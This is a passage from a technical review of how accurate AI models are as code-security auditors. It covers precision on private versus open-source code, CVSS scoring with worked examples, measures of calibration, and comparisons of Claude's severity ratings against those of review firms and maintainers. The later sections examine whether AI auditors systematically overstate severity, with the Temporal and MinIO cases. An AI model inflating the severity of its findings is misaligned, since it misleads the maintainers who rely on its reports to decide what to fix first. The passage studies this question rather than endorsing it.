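The same test included Semgrep's own product, which also ran on Opus 4.8 but used program analysis to list an application's endpoints and sinks and gave them to the model one at a time. Its recall was 43.5%, but its precision was 69.4%, slightly below that of the prompt alone. As with the memory-leak lists, information about where to look helped the model find more flaws. This test also measured precision, which didn't improve. Semgrep has a commercial interest in the comparison, but that is unlikely to have led it to understate its product's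 precision.

### Code that models have not seen before

Most of these tests used open-source programs, which models may have seen in training along with public reports of their flaws. *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* (Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, ASE 2025 software engineering conference) compared models' results on open-source and private code. It tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 100 vulnerabilities from open-source Java projects and 35 from Teamscale, a commercial code-analysis product. For each vulnerability, a model received only the files that developers later changed to fix it, and had to name the methods at fault.

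Average precision was 56% on the open-source projects and 34% on Teamscale, whose code is private. All five models did worse on Teamscale, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them. Dozono and colleagues attribute the drop to the models' familiarity with open-source code.

They tried to confirm this by splitting the open-source vulnerabilities by date. Precision was lower on those published from 2023 onwards, but the difference wasn't statistically significant for any model. The test was also weak because the later group had only 19 vulnerabilities, and the models could have been trained on many of those reports as well. Eighteen of the 19 were from 2023, and the models' training data ran to October 2023 or later.

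Average precision fell more for access-control flaws (from 59% to 33%) than for injection flaws (from 53% to 37%). However, every open-source case in the access-control group was a path traversal, and the Teamscale cases may have been other kinds. Teamscale is also a single product, and it is unusual in ways unrelated to its secrecy.

If the drop is real, missing context is another possible explanation. A model may know from training what a popular framework protects by default, but it has to read a private program to learn what that program protects. The models in this test often couldn't, because they received only a few files. Nobody has yet tested this explanation.

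### Newer models and the choice of counting rule

*PROBE* gives some idea of how accurate findings are from models released since most of these tests. Paina and colleagues had a panel of models judge 100 findings from each of nine models, with instructions to demonstrate each bug using realistic input. The panel confirmed 85% overall. The rate was between 64% and 73% for Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3, and between 89% and 95% for the other six. A person graded 180 of the findings without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 93% of those that both could decide.

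For every model, fewer than 9% of findings matched one of the 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. So the same kind of output can have a precision of 85% if a finding only has to be true, or below 9% if it has to match a bug on the list of fixes. Paina and colleagues estimate that even for a perfect auditor, one that found exactly the bugs maintainers would fix within five to ten years, only 26–47% of findings would match the 18-month list.

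Dozono and colleagues counted findings as false when they didn't match a documented fix. The project-scale study did the same in the part that used known vulnerabilities, so both probably understate precision. The 85% figure in *PROBE* would overstate precision in a security audit, because many real bugs are of no use to an attacker.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* suggests that newer models still misdiagnose code they have found. Its eight models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 sol. In 68% of the cases where an agent missed the vulnerability, it had reported a problem in a file containing the flaw but blamed a different mechanism. Directing these agents to the right file would not have been enough, though they may still have lacked code from elsewhere in the program. Some of the rejected findings may describe other real bugs, so the 68% measures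 failed diagnoses rather than false alarms.

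## How severity is scored and its calibration measured

An auditor can correctly identify a flaw and still misjudge its severity. Maintainers use severity ratings to decide what to fix first, so an inflated rating can put a minor flaw ahead of a dangerous one. The usual standard is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which converts eight judgements about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS.

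### From eight judgements to one score

CVSS calls the eight judgements base metrics. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) lists the values a scorer can choose in version 3.1 and the numerical weight of each.

| Base metric | Question | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | From where can the attacker strike? | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
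| Attack Complexity (AC) | Does the attack need special preparation? | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User Interaction (UI) | Must another person do something? | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope | Does the damage cross a security boundary? | Unchanged, Changed |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much secret data leaks? | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
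| Integrity (I) | How much data can the attacker alter? | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability (A) | How badly does the system stop working? | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

Scope selects one of two formulas and has no weight. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives both formulas. Each combines the last three weights into a loss, *L*, and then adds a term for how easy the attack is.

```text
L              = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
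Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Scope Unchanged:  Impact = 6.42 × L
                  Score  = Impact + Exploitability

Scope Changed:    Impact = 7.52 × (L − 0.029) − 3.25 × (L − 0.02)^15
                  Score  = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)
```

A flaw with no impact scores 0. Otherwise the scorer caps the total at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical. When Scope is Changed, the weights for Privileges Required also rise, to 0.68 for Low and 0.5 for High.

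The specification gives no reason for the constants or the fifteenth power. CVSS's maintainers rated a set of real vulnerabilities by judgement, and mathematicians they hired fitted an equation to the ratings. Mell and colleagues later asked 12 of the maintainers' experts to compare 66 combinations of metric values, which together cover 90% of the vulnerabilities in the NVD. The formula's scores differed from the nearest scores consistent with the experts' pooled comparisons by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. The formula is therefore a fair summary of expert opinion once someone has chosen the eight values, but the study didn't test whether people choose them correctly.

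### The invoice function scored three ways

In the original application, `export_invoice` has no severity to rate because administrators are already allowed to see every invoice. The impact metrics in CVSS 3.1 count only what a successful attack adds, such as new access, according to *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

As an example of a real flaw, suppose several companies share the application, and administrators are allowed to read and change only their own company's invoices. But the function accepts any invoice number, and it now also saves corrections before exporting the file, so an administrator at one company can read and alter another company's invoices. The attack works over the network, needs no preparation or help from a victim, leaves the system running and stays inside one security boundary.

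The first column below gives the score if `require_admin` were missing and anyone could do this. The second gives the score with the router's check in place. The third gives the score with the same check, but for a function that reveals only another company's invoice dates and changes nothing.

| | Open to anyone | Administrators only | Administrators only, slight disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileges Required | None | High | High |
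| Confidentiality, Integrity | High, High | High, High | Low, None |
| Exploitability | 3.887 | 1.235 | 1.235 |
| Impact | 5.177 | 5.177 | 1.412 |
| Sum | 9.064 | 6.412 | 2.647 |
| Score | 9.1, Critical | 6.5, Medium | 2.7, Low |

For the first column, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887. *L* is 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.8064, which makes the impact 5.177.

An auditor who misses the router's check will rate the flaw Critical when it is Medium. The check, a line in `routes.py`, lowers the score by about 2.65 points. The High band is only two points wide, so the rating drops from Critical straight to Medium. If the function could only read invoices, the same line would lower the score from 7.5 (High) to 4.9 (Medium).

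A scorer who has read the router must still choose a value for Privileges Required. An administrator at one customer doesn't control the whole shared system, so someone could argue for Low instead of High. That would make the score 8.1, a High severity rating.

Some protections don't belong in the base score. According to FIRST, the base metrics describe qualities that stay the same wherever the software runs, and the environmental metrics describe a particular user's installation. `require_admin` counts towards the base score because it is part of every copy of the application, but a web server that one customer has placed in front of it doesn't. Two people can therefore disagree about a flaw's severity if one is rating the software and the other is rating an installation of it.

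### What version 4.0 changed

INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0* lists the main changes in the version that FIRST released in 2023. The new version replaces Scope with separate metrics for damage to the vulnerable system and damage to other systems. It also splits Attack Complexity in two by adding a metric called Attack Requirements.

Version 4.0 replaces the formula with a lookup table. It sorts the metrics into six groups and gives each group a level, according to *CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC* by CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The table and a further algorithm then turn the levels into a score, with the same bands as before. One group covers Attack Vector, Privileges Required and User Interaction. The invoice flaw gets the highest of three levels in this group if anyone on the network can exploit it, and the middle level if only administrators can, so the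 router's check still matters.

FIRST (2023) tells scorers to assume the most severe values when they lack information about current threats or the user's environment. An outside auditor usually lacks both, so it will tend to produce the highest score the base metrics allow.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose an AI auditor and a reference judge both rate the severity of 100 real flaws. Each row of this invented table shows how the auditor rated the flaws that the judge placed at one level.

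| Judge's rating | Auditor: Low | Auditor: Medium | Auditor: High | Auditor: Critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Medium | 2 | 20 | 16 | 2 | 40 |
| High | 0 | 2 | 16 | 12 | 30 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 8 | 34 | 35 | 23 | 100 |

The auditor rated 51 flaws correctly, 40 one level too high, 4 two levels too high, and 5 one level too low. Five common measures summarise the table.

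| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 51 / 100 | 51% |
| Agreement within one level | (51 + 40 + 5) / 100 | 96% |
| Mean signed error | (40 × 1 + 4 × 2 − 5 × 1) / 100 | +0.43 levels |
| Share of Critical ratings upheld | 9 / 23 | 39% |
| Weighted kappa | 1 − 0.53 / 1.048 | 0.49 |

Weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement. The two ratings of a flaw are on average 0.53 levels apart. If the auditor had assigned the same number of each rating at random, they would be 1.048 levels apart on average. That figure is the sum, over every pairing of a judge's level with an auditor's level, of the judge's share of the first times the auditor's share of the second times the distance between them. Low and Critical, for example, contribute 0.20 × 0.23 × 3 = 0.138. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Some researchers square the distances,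 which penalises large errors more and would raise this auditor's kappa to 0.66, so a kappa is hard to interpret unless its author names the weights.

The auditor and the judge agree within one level on 96% of flaws, but the auditor overrates 44 flaws and underrates only five. Agreement within one level is easy to reach on a four-level scale. A rater that called every flaw Medium without reading it would agree with this judge within one level 90% of the time, and its kappa would be 0.

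Kappa also doesn't show the direction of the errors. If the judge and the auditor swapped ratings, the auditor would rate flaws too low instead of too high, and the mean signed error would change from +0.43 to −0.43. Exact agreement, agreement within one level and kappa would all stay the same, so readers of a study that reports only these three can't tell whether an auditor overstates severity.

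In statistics and machine learning, "calibration" has a different meaning, which applies to probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. A severity rating doesn't state a probability. If this auditor added "39% likely to be Critical" to each of its 23 Critical ratings, those probabilities would be calibrated, but the ratings would be just as inflated.

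### What a sample of high ratings hides

A low share of upheld ratings is often the main evidence that an auditor inflates severity, but a rater that errs at the same rate in both directions can produce one too. If 100 flaws are truly High, 300 are truly Medium, and the rater gives 20% of each group the other level, it will rate 140 flaws High, of which only 80 (57%) are truly High.

| True severity | Rated High | Rated Medium | Total |
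|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Medium | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 140 | 260 | 400 |

Of the 140 flaws rated High, only 80 (57%) really are. The rater misrates the same proportion of High and Medium flaws, but there are three times as many Medium flaws. If there were 300 High flaws and 100 Medium ones, 92% of the same rater's High ratings would be correct.

A reviewer who checks only the flaws rated High will find 60 overrated and none underrated, because the 20 underrated flaws were not rated High. The mean signed error in that sample is +0.43 levels, compared with +0.10 across all 400 flaws. This sampling bias is strongest at the top of the scale, since a flaw rated Critical can't be underrated.

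A reviewer can avoid this by sampling both piles. Checking 50 flaws from each would turn up about 21 overrated flaws in the High pile and 4 underrated ones in the Medium pile. Scaling those counts up to the full piles gives roughly 60 overrated and 20 underrated flaws. Dividing the 60 by the number of truly Medium flaws and the 20 by the number of truly High flaws then shows that the error rates are equal.

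Disclosure programmes rarely produce such a sample. Anthropic, for instance, contacts maintainers partly according to a finding's severity, so maintainers are likely to assess more of Claude's high-rated findings than its low-rated ones.

### Who the reference judge is

Every measure above treats the judge's rating as correct. The judge may be an expert reviewer, the maintainer or a public database. Anthropic records up to three ratings of a finding: Claude's own, an outside security firm's if one has reviewed the finding, and the maintainer's if they have published one.

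A reviewer at a security firm can apply one standard across many projects, but may know little about how people use this particular project. A maintainer is more likely to know about `require_admin`, but has a reason to choose a lower rating, because a severe one can embarrass the project and force a rushed fix. A busy maintainer may also copy the rating from the auditor's report, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the rating is correct.

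NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* says that its analysts assume the worst case when a public report leaves out details, and that they may score a vulnerability as high as 10.0 if they know nothing about it. If a report on the shared invoice application never mentioned the router, the analysts could reasonably assume that the attack needs no privileges and score it 9.1. An AI auditor that overlooked the router would then match the database's score exactly, but the maintainer would consider its rating two levels too high.

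NVD scores have also become less independent. The NVD used to score every vulnerability itself, even if the organisation that submitted it had already done so. As submissions grew, NIST (2026), the US standards institute that runs the database, announced that from April it would no longer routinely add its own score when the submitter had provided one. The submitter may be the software's vendor, so a newer score in the NVD may be the vendor's own.

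Whether a model's severity score counts as too high or too low can depend on which reference score it is compared with. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, discuss a report about a website that let users change their account's email address without re-entering their password. Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned that an attacker could use this to take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. The NVD scored it 3.5, and Huntr, a platform that pays people for reporting flaws, listed it at 8.1. The model's rating was one severity level above the NVD's and one level below Huntr's. The vendor and the researcher agree on Huntr's scores, and the researcher's reward usually grows with severity. Feng and colleagues compared NVD and Huntr scores for four reports. The scores differed on three, with the NVD's higher on one and lower on two.

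People disagree about severity too, sometimes even with their own earlier ratings, so perfect agreement with any one judge is an unrealistic target.

### How well models assign the metrics

In most tests of CVSS scoring, a model scores a known vulnerability from a written description. The results are only indirect evidence of how well an AI auditor would rate a flaw it found in code.

Feng and colleagues tested eight models, most of them now old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on 240 full reports from Huntr, using the platform's agreed scores as the reference. The best combination of model and prompt gave 49.6% of the reports the right level, while answering "Medium" every time would have been right for 39.2%. Depending on the combination, the models scored between 45% and 91% of reports too high and between 7% and 48% too low. These ranges imply that at least one combination erred about equally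 in both directions, but most of the errors were overestimates. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low reports.

After examining four reports in depth, Feng and colleagues attribute the inflated scores to three errors. Models score damage that a report says "could" follow as if it had been shown. In one case, an attacker could overwrite files but not read them, yet every model that gave a usable rating chose High for Confidentiality. Models also treat serious damage as a change of Scope, and they score the worst case when information is missing.

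That last habit is an error under Feng and colleagues' reading of CVSS, but it is the NVD's stated policy, so a benchmark that uses the NVD's scores may reward it.

*From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly which metrics are hard to score. It tested six models on short descriptions of more than 31,000 vulnerabilities. GPT-5 did best, with an average accuracy of 79%. The table compares GPT-5 with a rater that always picks the most common value.

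| Metric | GPT-5 | Most common value |
|---|---|---|
| User Interaction | 89% | 63% |
| Attack Vector | 88% | 73% |
| Attack Complexity | 85% | 84% |
| Integrity | 78% | 37% |
| Scope | 77% | 68% |
| Confidentiality | 76% | 45% |
| Privileges Required | 72% | 50% |
| Availability | 68% | 40% |

On Attack Complexity, which looks like one of its strengths, GPT-5 barely beat a rater that always answers "Low". It was least accurate on Availability and Privileges Required, and all the models tended to confuse None with Low on Privileges Required. GPT-5's accuracy averaged 79% across the eight metrics. If its errors were independent, it would get all eight right only about 15% of the time, though the true figure would be higher if errors cluster in the same descriptions.

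The best ways of combining the six models' answers raised average accuracy by only about one percentage point over GPT-5 alone. All six models were wrong about Availability for 28.7% of the vulnerabilities. Jafarikhah and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability descriptions often lack the facts needed for scoring.

*Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a study in which language models did better than simpler trained classifiers on Attack Vector and Attack Complexity, but worse on the three impact metrics.

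Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, trained a small model on vulnerabilities from 2022 and 2023, then tested it on 36,325 from 2024. Its scores were on average 0.33 points above the NVD's. It rated 7,568 vulnerabilities Critical, compared with 4,800 in the NVD, and 48.7% of its Critical ratings matched the NVD's. It gave a Low rating to only 11.4% of the vulnerabilities that the NVD rated Low.

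The selection trap partly explains the surplus of Critical ratings. The model gave a lower rating to 23% of the vulnerabilities that the NVD rated Critical, and a Critical rating to only about 12% of the rest. But the rest were more than six times as numerous, so the model raised more vulnerabilities to Critical than it lowered from it.

Dixit and colleagues also found upward errors in a simple classifier trained on the words and word pairs in each description. When it predicted the severity level directly, it rated roughly 4,700 vulnerabilities Critical, close to the NVD's total. When it predicted the eight metrics and the formula calculated the score from them, the number rose to 7,755, and the average error was +0.33 points, the same as the language model's. A classifier that picks the most likely value for each metric separately often produces the most common Critical combination, which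 scores 9.8. The classifier gave that score to 17.7% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 10.5% in the NVD.

Privileges Required was the hardest metric for the small language model, as it would be for an auditor who hadn't read `routes.py`. One vulnerability description mentioned both a "malicious user" and an administrative service. The NVD scored the flaw 7.2, inferring that the attacker had to be an administrator. The model got the other seven metrics right but rated the privileges required as "None", which raised the score to 9.8.

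Missing context can also make a rating too low. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (Pan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a report that synchronising files with Nextcloud Desktop could make private folders readable or writable by everyone. From the report alone, the Attack Vector could be Local or Network. Anyone who knows that Nextcloud is a cloud storage service will choose Network, as the NVD did, which gives a score of 9.1 (Critical). Choosing Local lowers the score to 7.7 (High).

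Pan and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 with four kinds of prompt, and all did much worse than an earlier model trained specifically for CVSS. Asking them to reason step by step didn't help. The researchers then built a system that looks up information about the affected project, summarises the report's screenshots and code, and passes everything to a language model trained to assign CVSS metrics. It beat the best earlier method by 5.3% to 35.2%, depending on the measure.

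## Whether AI auditors overstate severity more than people do

Anthropic's disclosure programme provides severity ratings for flaws that Claude models found themselves, unlike tests on written descriptions. It also provides ratings by outside security firms and maintainers. Most of the argument about these ratings concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first released only to selected companies and open-source developers.

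Between April and November, Anthropic and two security vendors published five comparisons of Claude's severity ratings with those of human reviewers. Claude agreed with the reviewers on nearly nine flaws in ten in two of the comparisons, but on fewer than half in another.

### Five comparisons

The first comparison favoured the model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that expert contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's bug reports by hand. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. However, Anthropic sent them only the most severe bugs, after another copy of the model had weeded out minor ones. Carlini and colleagues also didn't say whether the model's errors were mostly too high or too low. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* called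 the agreement impressive but incomplete, because Anthropic hadn't disclosed how often the model flagged safe code.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them High or Critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but rated only 1,094 (62.4%) High or Critical.

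These numbers are hard to reconcile with April's. The reviewers lowered 493 of the 1,587 real flaws, or 31%, to Medium or Low, so they agreed with the model's exact severity rating on at most 69%. The April sample was much smaller, and its flaws may have been easier to rate.

Echo, which sells software supply-chain security, compared Mythos Preview's ratings of 27 published flaws with independent CVSS scores and maintainers' ratings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that the model rated 13 of the flaws too high and one too low. The article also gives the totals at each level, and these fit only one table:

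| Mythos Preview's rating | Reference: Critical | Reference: High | Reference: Medium | Reference: Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| High | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Medium | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 27 |

Only one of the eight Critical ratings held up. Thirteen flaws were overrated by a combined 16 levels and one was underrated by a single level, so the 27 ratings were too high by an average of 15/27, or about 0.56 of a level. Two flaws, in Temporal and MinIO, account for five of the 16 levels. Without them, the average is 0.40.

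If errors were equally likely in either direction, a split as lopsided as 13 to 1 would occur only about once in 550 samples, so chance is a poor explanation. The choice of flaws may be a better one, because Mythos Preview had rated 23 of the 27 flaws High or Critical, and overrating is much easier to detect than underrating in such a sample.

The widest gap comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, by Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% High or Critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. Claude therefore overrated at least 40% of these findings by the maintainers' standard. Garrity doesn't say how many findings there were. Maintainers typically provide a rating by publishing a security advisory (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*,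 2026), so the sample probably leaves out many findings that they considered too minor to announce.

The most recent figures cover all the Claude models in the programme. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reported that by 2 November outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2%. In May, the firms had confirmed 1,726 of the first 1,900, which implies a rate of about 96% since then. The dashboard also compares Claude's severity ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings:

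| Claude's rating | Firm: Critical | Firm: High | Firm: Medium | Firm: Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |
| Total | 189 | 1,222 | 402 | 55 | 1,868 |

Claude and the firms agreed exactly on 88.0% of these findings and within one level on 97.9%. Claude rated 169 too high and 56 too low, and on average its ratings were only 0.08 of a level too high. Its Critical ratings were much less reliable than the rest. The firms upheld 56% of them (170 of 302), compared with 96% of its High ratings.

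### Why the results differ

The table below includes only real flaws from May, and gives an upper limit where the published figures don't determine exact agreement.

| Comparison | Flaws | Judge | High or Critical, Claude | High or Critical, judge | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, Carlini and colleagues | 198 | Contractors | Not given | Not given | 89% |
| May, Anthropic | 1,587 | Mostly outside firms | 100% | 69% | At most 69% |
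| Echo, from Help Net Security | 27 | Maintainers and independent scores | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| VulnCheck, Garrity | Not given | Maintainers | 91.5% | 51.3% | At most 60% |
| November, Anthropic | 1,868 | Outside firms | 77% | 76% | 88% |

Most of the rise from 69% in May to 88% in November probably comes from which findings were counted rather than from an improvement. In the November table, firms lowered only 57 of Claude's 1,430 High and Critical ratings to Medium or Low. Reviewers had already lowered 493 by May. Unless they later reversed hundreds of those decisions, the November table must leave out most of the findings they lowered.

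The table covers only findings on Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that it has reported to maintainers or plans to report. Anthropic prioritizes reporting Critical and High findings, so a flaw that Claude rates High and a firm rates Low is less likely to reach the ledger than one that both rate High. The 88% therefore describes findings that Anthropic selected partly because the firms also considered them severe.

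Comparing only flaws that the firms rated the same largely avoids this problem. Among the 1,222 that the firms rated High, Claude rated 110 too high and 33 too low. Among the 402 they rated Medium, it rated 31 too high and 4 too low. Claude still overrates flaws more often than it underrates them, but Anthropic also tends to send the findings that Claude rates most severe for review first, so overrated flaws are more likely to be in the table.

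The May figures have a different gap, because they include every High or Critical finding that reviewers had finished assessing, whatever they decided, but nothing that Mythos Preview had rated lower. If the reviewers' decisions were typical, about 1,745 of its 6,202 High and Critical findings would be real flaws that belonged at Medium or Low. Mythos Preview had also rated 16,817 candidates Medium or Low. If about one in ten of those belonged at High or Critical, it would have underrated about as many flaws as it overrated.

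In the November table, firms raised 38 (8.7%) of Claude's 438 Medium and Low ratings to High or Critical. The true share is probably smaller, because findings that firms rated highly are overrepresented in the ledger. Claude therefore probably overrates flaws on balance, but by less than the 31% figure from May suggests.

Severity ratings also depend on who assigns them. Firms rated 76% of the flaws in the November table High or above, while maintainers gave those ratings to about half of the flaws in VulnCheck's sample. The two samples contain different flaws, so these figures don't directly compare firms with maintainers, but they are a reason not to treat the two groups' ratings as interchangeable.

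False alarms complicate the comparison further, because a false alarm has no correct severity. Of the High and Critical ratings reviewed by May, 37.6% were wrong if false alarms count as overrated, and 31% if they are left out. The choice can matter more for a single project. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes how curl's security team reduced five findings to one Low-severity vulnerability, the only one a comparison of severity ratings would include.

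### Temporal: from Critical to Low

Temporal Server runs multi-step jobs, called workflows, and separates users' workflows into namespaces. Users can apply an operation, such as deletion, to a batch of workflows. The code for these batch operations checked the namespace's ID but not its name, then used the name to choose which workflows to change. A user could combine their own namespace's ID with the name of someone else's namespace.

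According to Claude's report in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026), the batch code then sent the request to a service called `internal-frontend`, which treats every caller as an administrator, so the service would carry out the operation in the victim's namespace. Claude found the flaw by reading the code and rated it Critical. The report includes no working demonstration.

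Temporal scored the same flaw 2.3, or Low. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5199* (2026), the attacker needs write permission in a namespace and must know or guess the ID of each target workflow. The server must also allow its internal components to act across namespaces, as it does when an installation includes `internal-frontend`. Claude named that service in its report but assumed it was present, without establishing whether a particular installation runs it or has another setup with the same effect.

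Someone could still argue that the Low rating understates the severity, because Temporal Cloud, the company's own hosted service, was also vulnerable. A customer who learned the ID of a workflow belonging to another customer on the same part of the service could have deleted that workflow.

One of the three levels between Claude's rating and Temporal's depends on the version of CVSS. Temporal used CVSS 4.0 and judged the attack difficult, the required privileges low, and the damage to data and availability limited. Under version 3.1, the same judgements give a score of 4.2, or 4.9 if the scorer decides that the damage crosses a security boundary, and both scores are Medium.

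Claude's rating is unlikely to have influenced Temporal's. Temporal's vulnerability became public on 1 April, more than five weeks before Anthropic sent its report.

### MinIO: from Critical to Medium

MinIO stores files across a cluster of servers, which exchange data through private web addresses. One of these addresses accepted file paths containing `../`, which means "go up one folder", so a caller could read files outside MinIO's storage folders.

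Few people could call the vulnerable address. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-42600* notes that MinIO doesn't create it on a single-server installation, and NVD's *CVE-2026-42600 Detail* specifies that the caller must already hold the cluster's root token, a signed credential that identifies them as its most powerful user. The servers use the same secret to recognise one another, so an attacker would need to have stolen the root password or taken over one of the servers. The flaw would then let them read any other file on the machine that the MinIO program could open, which is a real but modest gain for someone who already controls the cluster's storage.

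According to a copy of the finding on Vulners, a vulnerability search service, Claude rated the flaw Critical, a security firm rated it High and the maintainer rated it Medium. GitHub scored it 6.9 under CVSS 4.0, which is also Medium.

Overlooking the root token doesn't fully explain Claude's rating. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw that lets anyone on the network read secret data but not change it scores 7.5 (High). To reach Critical, Claude must have assumed more damage than the advisory describes or used a different standard. It may have counted what an attacker could do with a password found in one of the files, the kind of speculation that Feng and colleagues found in other models.

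Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from the ledger whether AI auditors overstate severity more than people do, because it gives severity levels without the CVSS choices behind them. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, criticised this omission and pointed out that Claude, the firms and the maintainers may have used different standards.

Help Net Security argues that the facts that lowered both ratings are hard to learn from source code. This is a fair defence of the model for Temporal, where the answer depended partly on what the operator had installed. The defence is weaker for MinIO, because MinIO's own code requires the token and omits the address on single servers.

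Anthropic later withdrew its MinIO report, and *ANT-2026-BRQZSDGZ · minio/minio* (2026) gives no reason. The flaw could still have been real, since Anthropic also withdraws entries that duplicate a known issue or that it has replaced with an edited version. MinIO fixed the flaw in April, and the public advisory still stands.

### The missing human comparison

None of the five comparisons includes ratings by human auditors who had found the same flaws. They compare Claude's ratings with those of people who checked its work, so they don't show whether Claude exaggerates more than a human in its position would.

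Human auditors also have reasons to rate flaws as severe, including the larger rewards on platforms such as Huntr. If bounty platforms published the severity each researcher first claimed beside the final rating, the difference would provide a baseline to compare Claude against. The comparison would need careful interpretation, because researchers who hope to be paid may exaggerate on purpose.

Anthropic's May account compares Mythos Preview with human testers only once, on false positives rather than severity. Cloudflare used the model to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them High or Critical. Its team considers the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers, but the account gives neither rate.

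People also disagree about severity. The security firm rated MinIO's flaw one level higher than the maintainer did, so an AI auditor that matched the firm's rating exactly would still have rated it higher than the maintainer. The NVD and Huntr also differed on most of Feng and colleagues' examples. These cases show that some disagreement is normal, but they are too few to show how much.

Public databases often can't supply a common reference either. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026), a report from another security vendor, found that the NVD had left 65% of open-source vulnerabilities without a CVSS score. The NVD hasn't given MinIO's flaw a score of its own. A study limited to flaws with NVD scores would therefore leave out many relevant ones, and the rest might not be typical.

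For models from other developers, the evidence comes mainly from tests on written reports. In tests by Feng and colleagues and by Dixit and colleagues, the models also tended to score flaws too high, so upward errors aren't unique to Claude. But neither test shows how a current model from another company rates flaws it has found itself. A list of final ratings, such as Microsoft's for the Windows flaws found with MDASH, can't show this without the system's first ratings.

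### Exaggeration or missing knowledge

One interpretation of this record is that models exaggerate severity. Claude's ratings are higher on balance than the judge's in all four comparisons that show which side rated higher. The judges' own interests are least likely to explain the May result, because nearly all of those judges worked for outside firms and had no product of their own to protect. They still lowered almost a third of the real flaws to Medium or Low.

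Another explanation is that severity depends on facts and policies that no outsider knows well. Anthropic takes this view, acknowledging that the firms' ratings "tend to be lower" and explaining that they take account of each project's own severity rules, which Claude can't see when it gives its rating. A maintainer also has a better idea of how people install the software. If so, a human researcher without this information would make similar mistakes.

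The second reading explains the Temporal case well. It also predicts that Claude will differ more from the maintainers than from the firms. These comparisons show that pattern, but the samples differ too much for it to be strong support. The gap may also arise because maintainers underrate flaws in their own software, and Temporal was judging a flaw that had affected its paying customers.

Missing knowledge is a weaker excuse for overstating severity when the knowledge is public. The scanner that crashed curl had read the project's disclosure policy and didn't report the crash as a vulnerability. A harness could give Claude the same kind of document before asking for a rating. Garrity suspects that Claude makes a generic judgement, and that a prompt from a specialist in severity would improve it. If either change lowered the ratings, much of the apparent exaggeration would be a fault in the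 harness.

The firms' agreement with Claude is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their ratings may not be independent of Claude's. Anthropic describes the reviewers as re-assessing each flaw's severity, which suggests that they can see Claude's rating when choosing their own. People who start from a suggested answer often stay close to it. If the firms do, they disagree with Claude more than the published figures show.

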